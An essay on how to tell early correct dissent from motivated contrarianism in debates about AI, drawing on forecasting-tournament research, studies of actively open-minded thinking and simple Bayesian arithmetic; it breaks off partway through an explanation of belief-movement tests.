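# How to tell well-founded dissent from motivated contrarianism in debates about AI

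## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard

Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) have always had dissenters, who reject what most informed observers believe about what the technology can do, how fast it will improve or how dangerous it is. Some see early what everyone later accepts, while others would dissent from almost anything. The practical problem is to tell them apart by their outward behaviour before events settle the dispute.

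Through much of the 1990s and 2000s, most AI researchers saw little future in neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and a few others kept working on them, and in 2012 a network that two of his students built with him won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years most of the field had adopted neural networks. In 2016 Hinton took another minority position, that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and demand was growing fast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

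An *anomaly* is an observation that the prevailing view did not lead people to expect and does not easily explain. The 2012 contest produced one. With five guesses allowed per image, the network missed about 15 percent of the images and its nearest rival missed about 26 percent. The previous year's gain had been two or three percentage points. An anomaly gives dissenters evidence to cite, but it doesn't prove them right, since a contest can be unrepresentative or a measurement faulty.

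*Early correct dissent* means rejecting the common view for reasons that later evidence supports, before most people accept them. Someone who backed neural networks in 2005 because of a coin toss would not qualify, because they were right only by luck. *Motivated contrarianism* means rejecting the common view because dissent itself brings attention, money, comfort or a sense of identity, regardless of the evidence.

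A blogger at Econlib (2024), who holds a few contrarian views but warns against becoming a contrarian, describes how the habit forms. A pundit becomes known for a bold claim, which may be true. The audience wants more of the same, rival pundits offer edgier material, and the pundit begins to look for evidence against X because "the elites say X." Some evidence exists against almost any claim, so the pundit will nearly always find some, whether X is true or false. What the pundit finds is therefore only weak evidence against X.

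### Being right and reasoning honestly

People often confuse whether a dissenter's claim is right with whether the dissenter reached it honestly. Hinton made a prediction about radiologists with a rough date, and that date has passed. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, reports that he has since admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. On the outward evidence, he was honest but mistaken. It is just as possible for someone to be right about a claim they would have made regardless of the evidence.

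| | Reasons honestly, as far as outsiders can see | Dissents because dissent pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Neural-network researchers who kept testing their programs on public problems while most of the field looked elsewhere | A columnist whose subscribers pay for debunking calls a new AI product a sham, as he calls every AI product. This one is a sham. |
| **Wrong** | Hinton on radiologists | A newsletter writer whose readers pay for alarm announces that AI will escape human control this year, as she did last year. It does not. |

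The examples in the last column are invented because outsiders seldom know a real person's motives well enough to place them there. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim cares about the rows. Most of what an observer can see of a dissenter's conduct is evidence about the columns, and it helps with the rows only to the extent that honest reasoning correlates with being right.

People who agree with the consensus can engage in motivated reasoning too, weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want. Companies that sell AI systems, and their investors, gain when people expect a lot from those systems. A researcher whose grants depend on the standard method has a reason to find fault with rival methods. People may also go along with a consensus they privately doubt. The economist Robin Hanson calls such situations conformity traps in *Best Case Contrarians*, and gives the example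 of investors who don't think much of cryptocurrency but feel they must buy it because other investors do. When this happens, fewer people have independently reached the consensus view than appear to hold it.

### Why the dissenter starts behind

Even if both sides are biased, one can be more accurate than the other. In an earlier post, *Contrarian Excuses*, Hanson (2009) argued that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that an honest contrarian should admit it. Neutral outsiders should therefore give most contrarian views a lower probability than the standard view, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. A contrarian who wants more credence than that has to point to what Hanson calls "strong outside indicators", which are features that outsiders can check and that correlate with contrarians being right.

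He then lists what contrarians offer instead. They mention Galileo, which shows only that contrarians are sometimes right. They say that experts have biases, but contrarians have at least as many. They complain that critics have answered in less detail than the advocates supplied, but advocates always write more about their own cause. Or they count only the opinions of people who have studied the matter closely, a group made up mostly of believers because critics lose patience sooner. These arguments all fail because a contrarian who is wrong can use them as easily as one who is right.

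This argument starts from Hanson's claim in *Best Case Contrarians* that, averaged over many topics, accuracy is highest at the median opinion and falls towards the extremes. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, though forecasting research lends it some support, since the average of many people's predictions generally beats one person's prediction. But averaging works by cancelling errors that differ from person to person, and in a conformity trap people share the same errors. So the penalty on dissent should be heavier where many people have judged independently than where they have mostly copied one another.

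Hanson also allows that a contrarian venture can be sensible even though most such ventures fail, provided the gain from success is large enough relative to the loss from failure. If one in twenty succeeds, the gain has to exceed nineteen times the loss. A dissenting research programme may meet this condition and deserve funding even though its central claim is probably false.

The argument is hard to apply to AI, for a reason that Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, set out in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014). A view is contrarian only relative to some group's opinion, and someone has to choose the group. On whether God exists, for example, most specialists in the arguments are theists, though most of them were theists before they took up the subject, while most philosophers and physicists are atheists. Muehlhauser expected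 the long-term effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can, to be extremely bad. A survey of the hundred most-cited AI authors suggested that they somewhat disagreed with him. His impression, though, was that those researchers knew current methods well but had seldom thought much about long-term effects. The people who had thought about those effects, himself included, had no standard credential and no special record of accurate forecasts. They may also have chosen the subject because they were already convinced.

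Even when people agree on which experts to ask, the experts' answers can vary from one poll to the next. Muehlhauser cites two polls, taken two years apart, in which participants at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics answered the same question about when a useful quantum computer would exist. Nobody answered "50–100 years" in the earlier poll, but 21 percent did in the later one.

He looks for an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of experts and, where he finds none, stops trying to label the view and stays very uncertain. This limits where Hanson's penalty applies. When a claim is about what an existing AI system can do, there is usually a recognisable group of people who have tested such systems, and disagreeing with them should count somewhat against a dissenter. But there may be no consensus informed enough to justify the penalty when the claim is about the effects of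 machines that nobody has built yet.

### The arithmetic of signs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 dissenting claims and 50 of them are right. The *base rate*, the chance that a claim of this kind is true before we know anything else about it, is 5 percent. A *sign* is an observable behaviour taken as evidence for or against a dissenter being right. If 60 percent of the dissenters who are right show a certain sign, and 20 percent of those who are wrong do, its *likelihood ratio* is 60 divided by 20, or 3, meaning the sign is three times as common among dissenters who are right.

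Of the 50 right claims, 30 come with the sign. Of the 950 wrong ones, 190 do. An observer who listens only to dissenters showing the sign therefore hears 220 claims, of which 30 are right, about 14 percent. A second sign of equal strength, independent of the first, keeps 18 of the 30 and 38 of the 190. Now 18 claims in 56 are right, about 32 percent. The same sum is quicker in odds:

odds after the signs = odds before × likelihood ratio of sign 1 × likelihood ratio of sign 2

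Each sign triples the odds that the dissenter is right, from 1 to 19 at the start to 3 to 19 after one sign and 9 to 19 after two. A third such sign would raise them to 27 to 19, a probability of about 59 percent, and make the dissenter more likely right than wrong for the first time. But an observer who insists on even two signs ignores 32 of the 50 people who were right.

Much depends on what share of dissenting claims turn out to be right, which nobody has measured for AI. If the share were 20 percent, the same two signs would raise the chance that a claim is right to 69 percent. People who disagree about a dissenter may agree about every sign and differ only over which past claims to count as similar.

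The multiplication also assumes that the signs are independent, and they seldom are. A careful temperament produces several of them at once, so an observer who has seen two learns little from a third. Someone who knows what careful people sound like can also fake the whole set. Suppose that, among dissenters who show the first sign, 90 percent of those who are right and 70 percent of those who are wrong also show the second. Then the second sign leaves 27 right claims and 133 wrong ones, and the chance that a claim is right rises from 14 percent to 17 percent, not to the 32 percent that independent signs would give.

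### How forecasting researchers keep score

Much of the measured evidence on which habits go with accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set five university groups competing to put the most accurate probabilities on world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. IARPA chose 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's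 degree, and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and ways of working: alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effects of training and teamwork from the traits of people who seek them out. After the first year they took the 60 best performers, five from each of the twelve conditions and roughly the top 2 percent, and placed them in five teams of twelve, calling them *superforecasters*. In the second year the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that their performance did not fall back towards the average, as some experts had expected it to.

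Forecasters in the project competed on the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened, where lower is better. The project's version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. If nine of ten such events happen, the forecaster averages 0.18. Someone who was certain all ten would happen would average 0.20, and someone who always said 50 percent would average 0.50.

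The 90 percent forecaster in this example has perfect *calibration*, meaning that the forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The project's volunteers came fairly close. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found overconfidence of about 3 percent across 494,552 forecasts over three years. But good calibration is not enough to pick out a correct dissenter. An observer who gave a 5 percent chance to each of the 1,000 claims above would be perfectly calibrated but have no idea which 50 to believe. Telling them apart takes what Mellers, Ungar and colleagues call *resolution*, the skill of giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not.

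A single outcome is a poor measure of any of this. One question in the first year asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20 percent, about the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered the figure as quiet weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone.

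The project also shows how much signs of accuracy overlap. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) compared three kinds of information about 743 forecasters: their abilities and habits of thought, the conditions they worked in, and their behaviour during the tournament. Separately, these accounted for roughly 10, 12 and 29 percent of the differences in accuracy. Together they accounted for 41 percent, compared with the 50 percent or so expected if they were independent. The forecasting questions also closed within fourteen months and were then scored, which will not be possible for many disputes about AI for years.

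In the meantime, we can judge dissent in six main ways. Five depend on the dissenter: how open-minded they are, how they revise their beliefs, what they say would prove their claim wrong, how accurate their past predictions were, and what their motives are. The sixth is to judge the argument without considering who made it.

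## Judging dissenters by open-mindedness

One way to choose among dissenters is to listen to those who look for evidence against their own claims. The pundit in the Econlib post looks only for evidence against X, while a dissenter who also looks hard for evidence in favour of X could discover that they are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a search turns up a serious flaw in 80 percent of wrong dissenting claims and, by mistake, in 20 percent of right ones, and that people who search honestly drop a claim when they find a flaw. Of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, 50 of them right, 40 right claims and 190 wrong ones would survive. About 17 percent of the surviving claims would be right, up from 5 percent of the original claims.

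A motivated contrarian has little reason to search like this, because finding a flaw would mean giving up whatever they gain from dissenting. An observer who doesn't know who is right can also often see whether someone has searched. Psychologists have studied the habit and its link with accuracy, and their results support the case, though less strongly than the invented numbers do.

### Baron's idea and how psychologists measure it

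Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a 1985 book that good thinking depends on how people search for possibilities, evidence and goals, and on how fairly they use what they find. His term for the ideal was *actively open-minded thinking* (AOT), the disposition to look for evidence against one's view, weigh it fairly and revise the view accordingly. Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) split AOT into three parts in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*. People should search as much as the question's importance warrants, look for reasons their first answer might be wrong, and match their confidence to the amount and quality of their thinking.

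A dissenter can be fully open-minded and still be nearly sure that everyone else is wrong, if the evidence justifies that much confidence. Baron and High (2019) point out in *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues* that thinking should stop once it is no longer worth the effort, so someone who weighs both sides endlessly falls short of open-mindedness too.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in 1997. It had grown to 41 statements by 2007, according to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023). Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a version with 13 statements, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) used seven statements and a scale from 1 to 7 in *The role of actively open-minded thinking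 in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*. Their respondents rated, for example, whether people should consider evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, whether being persuaded by an opposing argument shows good character, and whether changing your mind shows weakness. Agreeing with the first two raises the score. The researchers reverse the scale for the third, so a 2 counts as a 6. A person who marks 6, 6 and 2 therefore averages 6 on these items.

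### How well high scorers judge

Haran and colleagues studied what kind of person keeps gathering information before making an estimate, and whether doing so improves the estimate. They compared AOT with three other traits that might also make someone persist: *need for cognition* (enjoyment of hard thinking), *grit* (perseverance towards long-term goals) and *maximising* (insisting on the best option instead of settling for a good enough one).

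In the first experiment, 183 Americans saw scattered objects on a screen for four seconds, such as 47 balls in four colours. They judged which type was the most common and gave a range they were 80 percent sure contained the total number of objects. They could look again as often as they liked, and looked 5.7 times on average. They picked the right type 72 percent of the time, but their ranges contained the true total only 52 percent of the time.

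People who looked more often did better. The number of looks correlated at 0.42 with picking the right type and at 0.31 with giving a range that contained the total. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other.) AOT accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how often people looked, 3 percent in picking the right type and 8 percent in the ranges. None of the rival traits predicted accuracy. Grit had a slight link with the number of looks, which disappeared once the researchers allowed for age.

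High scorers might have done better because they looked more or because they made better use of each look. To separate the two, Haran and colleagues gave 220 new participants a fixed number of looks. The share of right choices was 61 percent with two looks, 72 percent with five and 71 percent with eight, and AOT no longer predicted anything. In this task, then, the whole advantage came from gathering more information. But dissenters always have a prior view, and these participants had none about coloured balls, so the experiment could not show whether high scorers are fairer to evidence against a view they already hold.

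In the last experiment, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season. Before each prediction they could click for up to ten facts, such as a team's record or its injuries, and on average they took about two. In the six games that the team with the better record won, AOT was again the only trait that predicted how many facts people gathered (explaining 5 percent of the differences between people) and how many winners they picked (4 percent). People with high AOT scores were also less overconfident. In the four games that the weaker team won, people who had gathered more facts did much worse, with a correlation of −0.50. People with high AOT scores also tended to do slightly worse in those games, though that difference might be chance.

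This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find early correct dissenters among the open-minded, because dissenting early and correctly is like predicting an upset. When the available evidence is misleading, the people who collect the most of it will mostly side with the consensus. But an observer judging a particular dissenter needs to know whether careful people who back an underdog are right more often than careless people who do. The football results do not settle that question, though they do suggest that careful people back underdogs less often.

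### How much it counts among forecasters

The forecasting tournament is a tougher test because its questions were about real events. Before the tournament, Mellers and colleagues gave their 743 forecasters the seven-statement questionnaire, along with tests of intelligence and political knowledge. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy. A positive number means that people who scored higher on that measure tended to make better forecasts.

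| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the forecaster revised a forecast | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| AOT | 0.10 |

AOT on its own accounted for about 1 percent of the differences in accuracy. When Mellers and colleagues predicted accuracy from AOT, intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork together, AOT did not detectably improve the prediction, though it had a small independent link to accuracy in a later model that included effort. All the measures together correlated with accuracy at 0.64, which corresponds to the 41 percent of the differences mentioned earlier.

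The true link could be somewhat stronger than the measured one. These volunteers averaged 5.9 out of 7 on AOT and none scored below 4, so there were few closed-minded people to compare them with, which probably lowered the correlation. The questionnaire is also noisy, but the usual correction for noise in both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.13.

A correlation of 0.10 between AOT and forecasting accuracy is weak evidence. If both measures follow bell curves, about 53 percent of the more accurate half of forecasters would score above the median on AOT, compared with about 47 percent of the less accurate half. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so if 5 percent of dissenting claims are right, a high AOT score raises the chance that a dissenter's claim is right to less than 6 percent. The same calculation for revising forecasts, which the next section covers, gives a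 ratio of about 2 and a chance of about 9 percent. Both calculations assume that measures that correlate with accuracy among forecasters also correlate with being right among dissenters, which nobody has tested.

Tetlock had earlier drawn a related contrast between two kinds of expert, based on an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* know one big thing and use it to explain as much as they can, while *foxes* know many smaller things and combine them case by case. In a study published in 2005, Tetlock asked political experts about events up to five years ahead. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, but the foxes were less overconfident than the hedgehogs. When Mellers and colleagues asked their own forecasters whether they were more like hedgehogs or foxes, the answers had no significant link with accuracy, though one self-rating is a crude measure.

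Tetlock's result fits the case for open-mindedness, but it concerns average performance over many questions. A hedgehog who applies a wrong idea everywhere will do badly, but one with a right idea may hold on to it through years in which the evidence looks poor, as some of the researchers who kept working on neural networks perhaps did. Fox-like habits are probably more useful for deciding whose general predictions to trust than for deciding which stubborn specialist is right about their own subject.

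*Trust and Contested Beliefs*, a later study of about 680 people by Stanovich and Toplak, provides evidence on dissent itself. Participants judged conspiracy theories that investigators had looked into for years, some of which had turned out to be true. People with strong anti-establishment attitudes were more likely to believe both the true theories (a correlation of 0.49) and the false ones (0.48), and were no better than others at telling them apart. AOT had a correlation of 0.36 with telling them apart, the highest of any trait in the study. High scorers were less likely to believe the false theories (−0.38) but no more likely than others to believe the true ones (0.04).

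A general taste for dissent made people both right and wrong more often, roughly as one would expect of a motivated contrarian. Open-mindedness reduced wrong claims but neither raised nor lowered the number of right ones, so it can still help an observer choose among dissenters. However, the theories in the study were old, and participants could have learned the verdicts from news reports, so the results do not show who would have judged correctly at the start.

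### What it means to look for evidence against oneself

The best-known experiment on the habit of looking only for confirmation is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. Most people who try this soon guess a rule such as "numbers that go up by two". They test 6, 8, 10 and perhaps 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time, and confidently announce their guess. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 found it without first announcing a wrong one.

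Psychologists long took this as proof that people seek only confirmation, and concluded that people should instead try cases their idea rules out. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this advice is sometimes wrong. People try cases they expect to fit, and whether this can expose a mistake depends on how their guess relates to the real rule. The table shows what happens to someone who guesses "goes up by two" under three different real rules.

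| Real rule | Trying sets that go up by two | Trying sets that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Always "yes", so the mistake stays hidden | 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes", which exposes it |
| Any three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no", which exposes it | 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes", which exposes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no", which exposes it | Always "no", so the mistake stays hidden |

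Wason had chosen the one arrangement in which testing cases that fit a wrong guess could never refute it. When a guess is too broad, as in the bottom row, only testing cases that fit it can refute it.

The same holds for claims about AI. Suppose a doubter says that current systems fail at long tasks that need planning. If the systems fail only when the setting is also unfamiliar, the doubter will find this out by giving them long planning tasks, because they will complete some of them. If the systems fail at all long tasks, the same test will always confirm the claim, and only a long task that needs no planning would show that planning was not the cause. Onlookers therefore should not fault dissenters merely for testing cases where they expect their claims to hold. It is more useful to ask whether the test could have shown the claim to be wrong.

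Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the puzzle that people solve much more often. Ryan Tweney and colleagues used the same rule in 1980, but labeled each set DAX or MED instead of "yes" or "no". Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected not to fit. But they treated DAX and MED as two separate rules, made a guess about each, and tried sets they expected to fit each guess. To propose a MED, they had to leave the familiar pattern, so they came across sets that refuted their first idea. By analogy, a dissenter can look for flaws in their own view, and can also treat the opposing view as a claim with its own predictions and look for cases where those predictions hold.

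### What an onlooker can see

Nobody can watch another person think, but much of this behaviour leaves traces in public argument:

- Dissenters gather information before taking a position. A critic of an AI system has used its current version, and a critic of a safety study has read the study and not only the headline. This is the habit that linked AOT with accuracy in the experiments by Haran and colleagues.
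- They go looking for objections instead of waiting for critics to bring them. Erceg and colleagues use this difference to separate the highest level of open-mindedness from the middle one.
- They try to make the other side's claim succeed. Someone who thinks a system cannot do a job works seriously at getting it to do the job. Someone who thinks its safeguards will fail looks for the conditions in which they hold.
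- They publish the results that went against them beside those that went their way.
- They are surer of some of their claims than of others, and the differences follow the evidence. A person who is equally certain about next year's products and the next century has probably not adjusted to either.

These signs are strongly related and hard to judge from a distance. A dissenter may have searched thoroughly in private but written a short, one-sided column because the editor allowed only 600 words.

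### Objections and replies

The questionnaires measure what people approve of, which may differ from what they do. Erceg and colleagues point out that respondents can agree with the standards of good thinking to make themselves look better, and that scores are often high. They therefore wrote realistic scenarios and had respondents choose among three courses of action. In one, a doctor tells a person without symptoms that an unpleasant and risky operation is unnecessary. The highest-scoring choice is to look for evidence that this welcome advice is wrong. People who endorsed open-minded standards on the older questionnaire also tended to choose the open-minded actions, so the questionnaire measures more than self-flattery. Choosing an action on paper is still easier than taking it. Haran and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they counted how often people actually looked or clicked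 for more information, and high scorers did so more often. Few public dissenters have filled in the questionnaire, so observers must rely on their conduct.

Stanovich and Toplak found a fault in statements that they and their colleagues had written to measure open-mindedness. Many of these concern whether people should change their "beliefs" when evidence goes against them. A religious respondent may think of faith in God, while a secular one may think of something easy to give up, such as a preference for one supermarket over another. The secular person will then score higher even if both are equally open-minded. Short questionnaires full of such statements gave correlations with religiosity as strong as −0.70, whereas the group's own longer versions gave −0.25 to −0.40. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak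 add that everyone who wrote the items was secular, and that they would have noticed the bias sooner had it run the other way.

The repaired questionnaire avoids the word. Other results hold up, since the statements without it predict superstition and belief in conspiracy theories just as well. But the word appears in four of the seven statements that Haran and colleagues used, and Mellers and colleagues used the same seven. AI disputes have a similar problem, because people with little connection to AI can easily promise to change their minds about it, and they may look more open-minded than someone who has spent a career on it.

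A more serious objection is that scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) do not predict who avoids *myside bias*, which Baron (2021) describes as searching and reasoning in ways that favour conclusions already strong in the thinker's mind. Avoiding this bias is close to the definition of AOT. Yet Stanovich and Toplak review studies in which people produced arguments on an issue or rated other people's arguments, and high scorers favoured their own side as much as low scorers did. In a study by Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed about climate change more than those with low scores, though a later study did not find the same pattern.

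Their explanation is that some beliefs are *convictions*, tied to a person's values and sense of self. We can check whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but we can't settle in the same way whether Americans spend too much on health care, and people defend their view of that as their own. In AI, the share of a test's problems that a system solved can be checked, while whether society is rushing into the technology is a matter of conviction. Myside bias also varies more by belief than by person, so people who are very one-sided about one subject are not especially likely to be one-sided about another. If so, a dissenter's fairness about economics or medicine is weak evidence of their fairness about AI, particularly if they are known for their views on AI.

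Results from the conspiracy study soften this a little. Stanovich and Toplak also had participants rate nine contested statements that appeal to liberals, including the claim that Donald Trump's campaign staged the attempt to assassinate him in July 2024. Liberals were more likely to accept each of the nine. High AOT scorers, who tended to be liberal, were not significantly more likely to accept any and were significantly less likely to accept five, which looks like resistance to their own side. But the researchers recorded which statements people accepted, not how they weighed arguments for and against, so the finding does not cancel the earlier ones. In their 2023 article, they recommend presenting a person with evidence against a particular belief they hold and seeing how they handle it. An onlooker can follow that advice by ignoring a dissenter's general reputation for fairness and reading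 how they handled the best recent evidence against their position on AI.

Finally, open-mindedness is easy to fake. Baron and High gave 100 adults pairs of statements that differed mainly in whether the speaker acknowledged the other side. One speaker said only that the US health law known as Obamacare had been devastating, while another first granted that it had helped some people. The more strongly participants endorsed actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the more extra trust they gave to the speaker who made the concession, with a correlation of 0.36. In a second study of another 100 adults, those who endorsed AOT more strongly also gave more credit to sources who said "probably" where certainty was unjustified. These listeners are responding sensibly to a real cue, but a concession takes only half a sentence, and a contrarian who learns to include one can win over the most careful part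 of the audience.

The remedy is to give weight to open-mindedness when it is difficult or risky to show. Erceg and colleagues preferred scenarios in which the open-minded choice met an obstacle, such as lack of time or other people's disapproval, so that respondents could not pick it merely because it sounded good. Similarly, in public argument, a writer whose readers doubt AI might devote a whole column to a system that did what the writer had expected it to fail at, or a campaigner against AI risk might publicise a safety test that went well. Either may lose readers or donors. Dissenters who are wrong can do these things too, but probably less often than they write "to be fair".

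## Judging dissenters by how they revise their beliefs

An observer can note what a dissenter says about a disputed claim and see whether it changes in response to news, rather than asking how open-minded the dissenter is. An honest dissenter's view should shift when the evidence does. A motivated contrarian's view should stay the same, or change only when their audience's does, because most news about AI doesn't affect what they gain from dissent.

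*Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the forecasting project, quotes Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, who wrote that the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster is "perpetual beta", a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself. Judging people by how they revise their beliefs also suits disputes about AI, because those revisions happen long before anyone knows who was right.

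### How good forecasters revise

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed forecasts from all four years of the tournament, 2011 to 2015. They studied 515 volunteers who worked alone, without seeing other people's forecasts, and who had each revised a forecast on at least ten of the 481 questions. They measured three habits:

- *Frequency* is how many forecasts a person makes on a question, counting the first one.
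- *Magnitude* is how many percentage points the forecast moves, on average, when the person changes it.
- *Confirmation* is how often a person returns to a question only to enter the same number again. Confirmations do not count towards frequency.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency by a certain date. She later enters 25 percent again, then raises it to 45 and cuts it to 9. Her frequency is three, because the repeated 25 counts as a confirmation and not as a new forecast. One of her four entries is therefore a confirmation, and her magnitude, the average size of her changes, is (20 + 36) / 2 = 28 points. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, moved 20 points at a time, and confirmed an earlier forecast in 19 percent of entries.

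The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half and used the person's habits in one half to predict their accuracy in the other, repeating this fifty times. People's habits were consistent across the two halves, with a correlation of 0.98 for frequency and 0.79 for magnitude. The correlation for accuracy was 0.75.

Volunteers who revised their forecasts in smaller steps were more accurate (a correlation of 0.45), as were those who revised more often (0.32). Mellers and colleagues found a stronger correlation for revision frequency, 0.49, but their forecasters included people who worked in teams. How often volunteers confirmed their forecasts had almost no link with accuracy on its own. But among people who revised equally often and by similar amounts, those who confirmed more were slightly less accurate.

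The table divides the volunteers at the middle value of each habit, which was 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per change.

| Habit | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
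| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

With a correlation of 0.45, revising beliefs in small steps is about as strong a sign as the frequent revision that Mellers and colleagues measured. Seeing a dissenter do this would therefore also raise a 5 percent chance that they are right to only about 9 percent.

### Good starts and good follow-up

People who revised in small steps made more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They did not work harder than others, but they did better on reasoning tests. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start, but how often people revised was the best predictor of how accurate their last forecast would be. Frequent revisers also logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

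Forecasters can't become more accurate just by making smaller changes to their forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been 30 percent smaller, the scores became up to 4 percent worse. Making every change 20 to 30 percent larger improved the scores by 0.3 percent. Good forecasters made small changes because their earlier forecasts were already good, and they seem to have known this.

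The project randomly assigned about half the volunteers to an hour of training, where they were taught to start from base rates, combine sources that disagree and revise when they learned something new. Although they were not told to take small steps, their revisions were about 12 percent smaller than those of untrained forecasters, and their forecasts were 8 to 10 percent more accurate. They also revised 15 percent more often, though that difference might be due to chance. The researchers estimate that smaller steps accounted for 29 percent of the gain in accuracy. Trained forecasters probably took smaller steps because they started from base rates rather than the latest news story, so they had less to correct when the next one appeared.

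These results are harder to apply to public dissenters. The project scored its volunteers for accuracy and mostly asked Americans about foreign politics, where few of them had much at stake. Volunteers who barely revised their forecasts had probably started with good ones. A dissenter with a newsletter may barely revise for the same reason, or because they would lose readers by changing their position, and outsiders can't tell which. Frequent revision is probably the better sign in public disputes, since it at least suggests that the dissenter has been following the news.

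The value of small revisions also depends on the kind of question. In 73 percent of the tournament's questions, timing mattered and the status quo held, as when a leader who might have fallen by a certain date did not. Cautious forecasters who lower their probability a little each week do well on such questions. On the rest, the advantage of small revisions was only about a third as large and could have been chance, while the advantage of frequent revision was nearly as large as before. This is weak evidence, because only 165 volunteers answered enough of these questions to study. But dissenters often predict upheaval, and those predictions resemble the questions where something changed. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, where a single result can rightly change everyone's mind. Disputes over what AI can do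 are sometimes like this, because the release of one system can settle a question people have argued over for years.

### How much movement is too much

A person can also revise their beliefs too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test for this that does not require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw or what the right probability was.

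The test compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. A forecaster who gives an event probability p has *uncertainty* of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent (0.25) and zero at 0 or 100 percent. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, who starts from sound probabilities and responds correctly to each piece of evidence, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

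The reason is that rational forecasters cannot predict the direction of their own next change. Someone who expects to be at 30 percent tomorrow should be at 30 percent today. Suppose a forecast goes from p to q. Then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average. The same is true of every later change, so it is true of the whole path.

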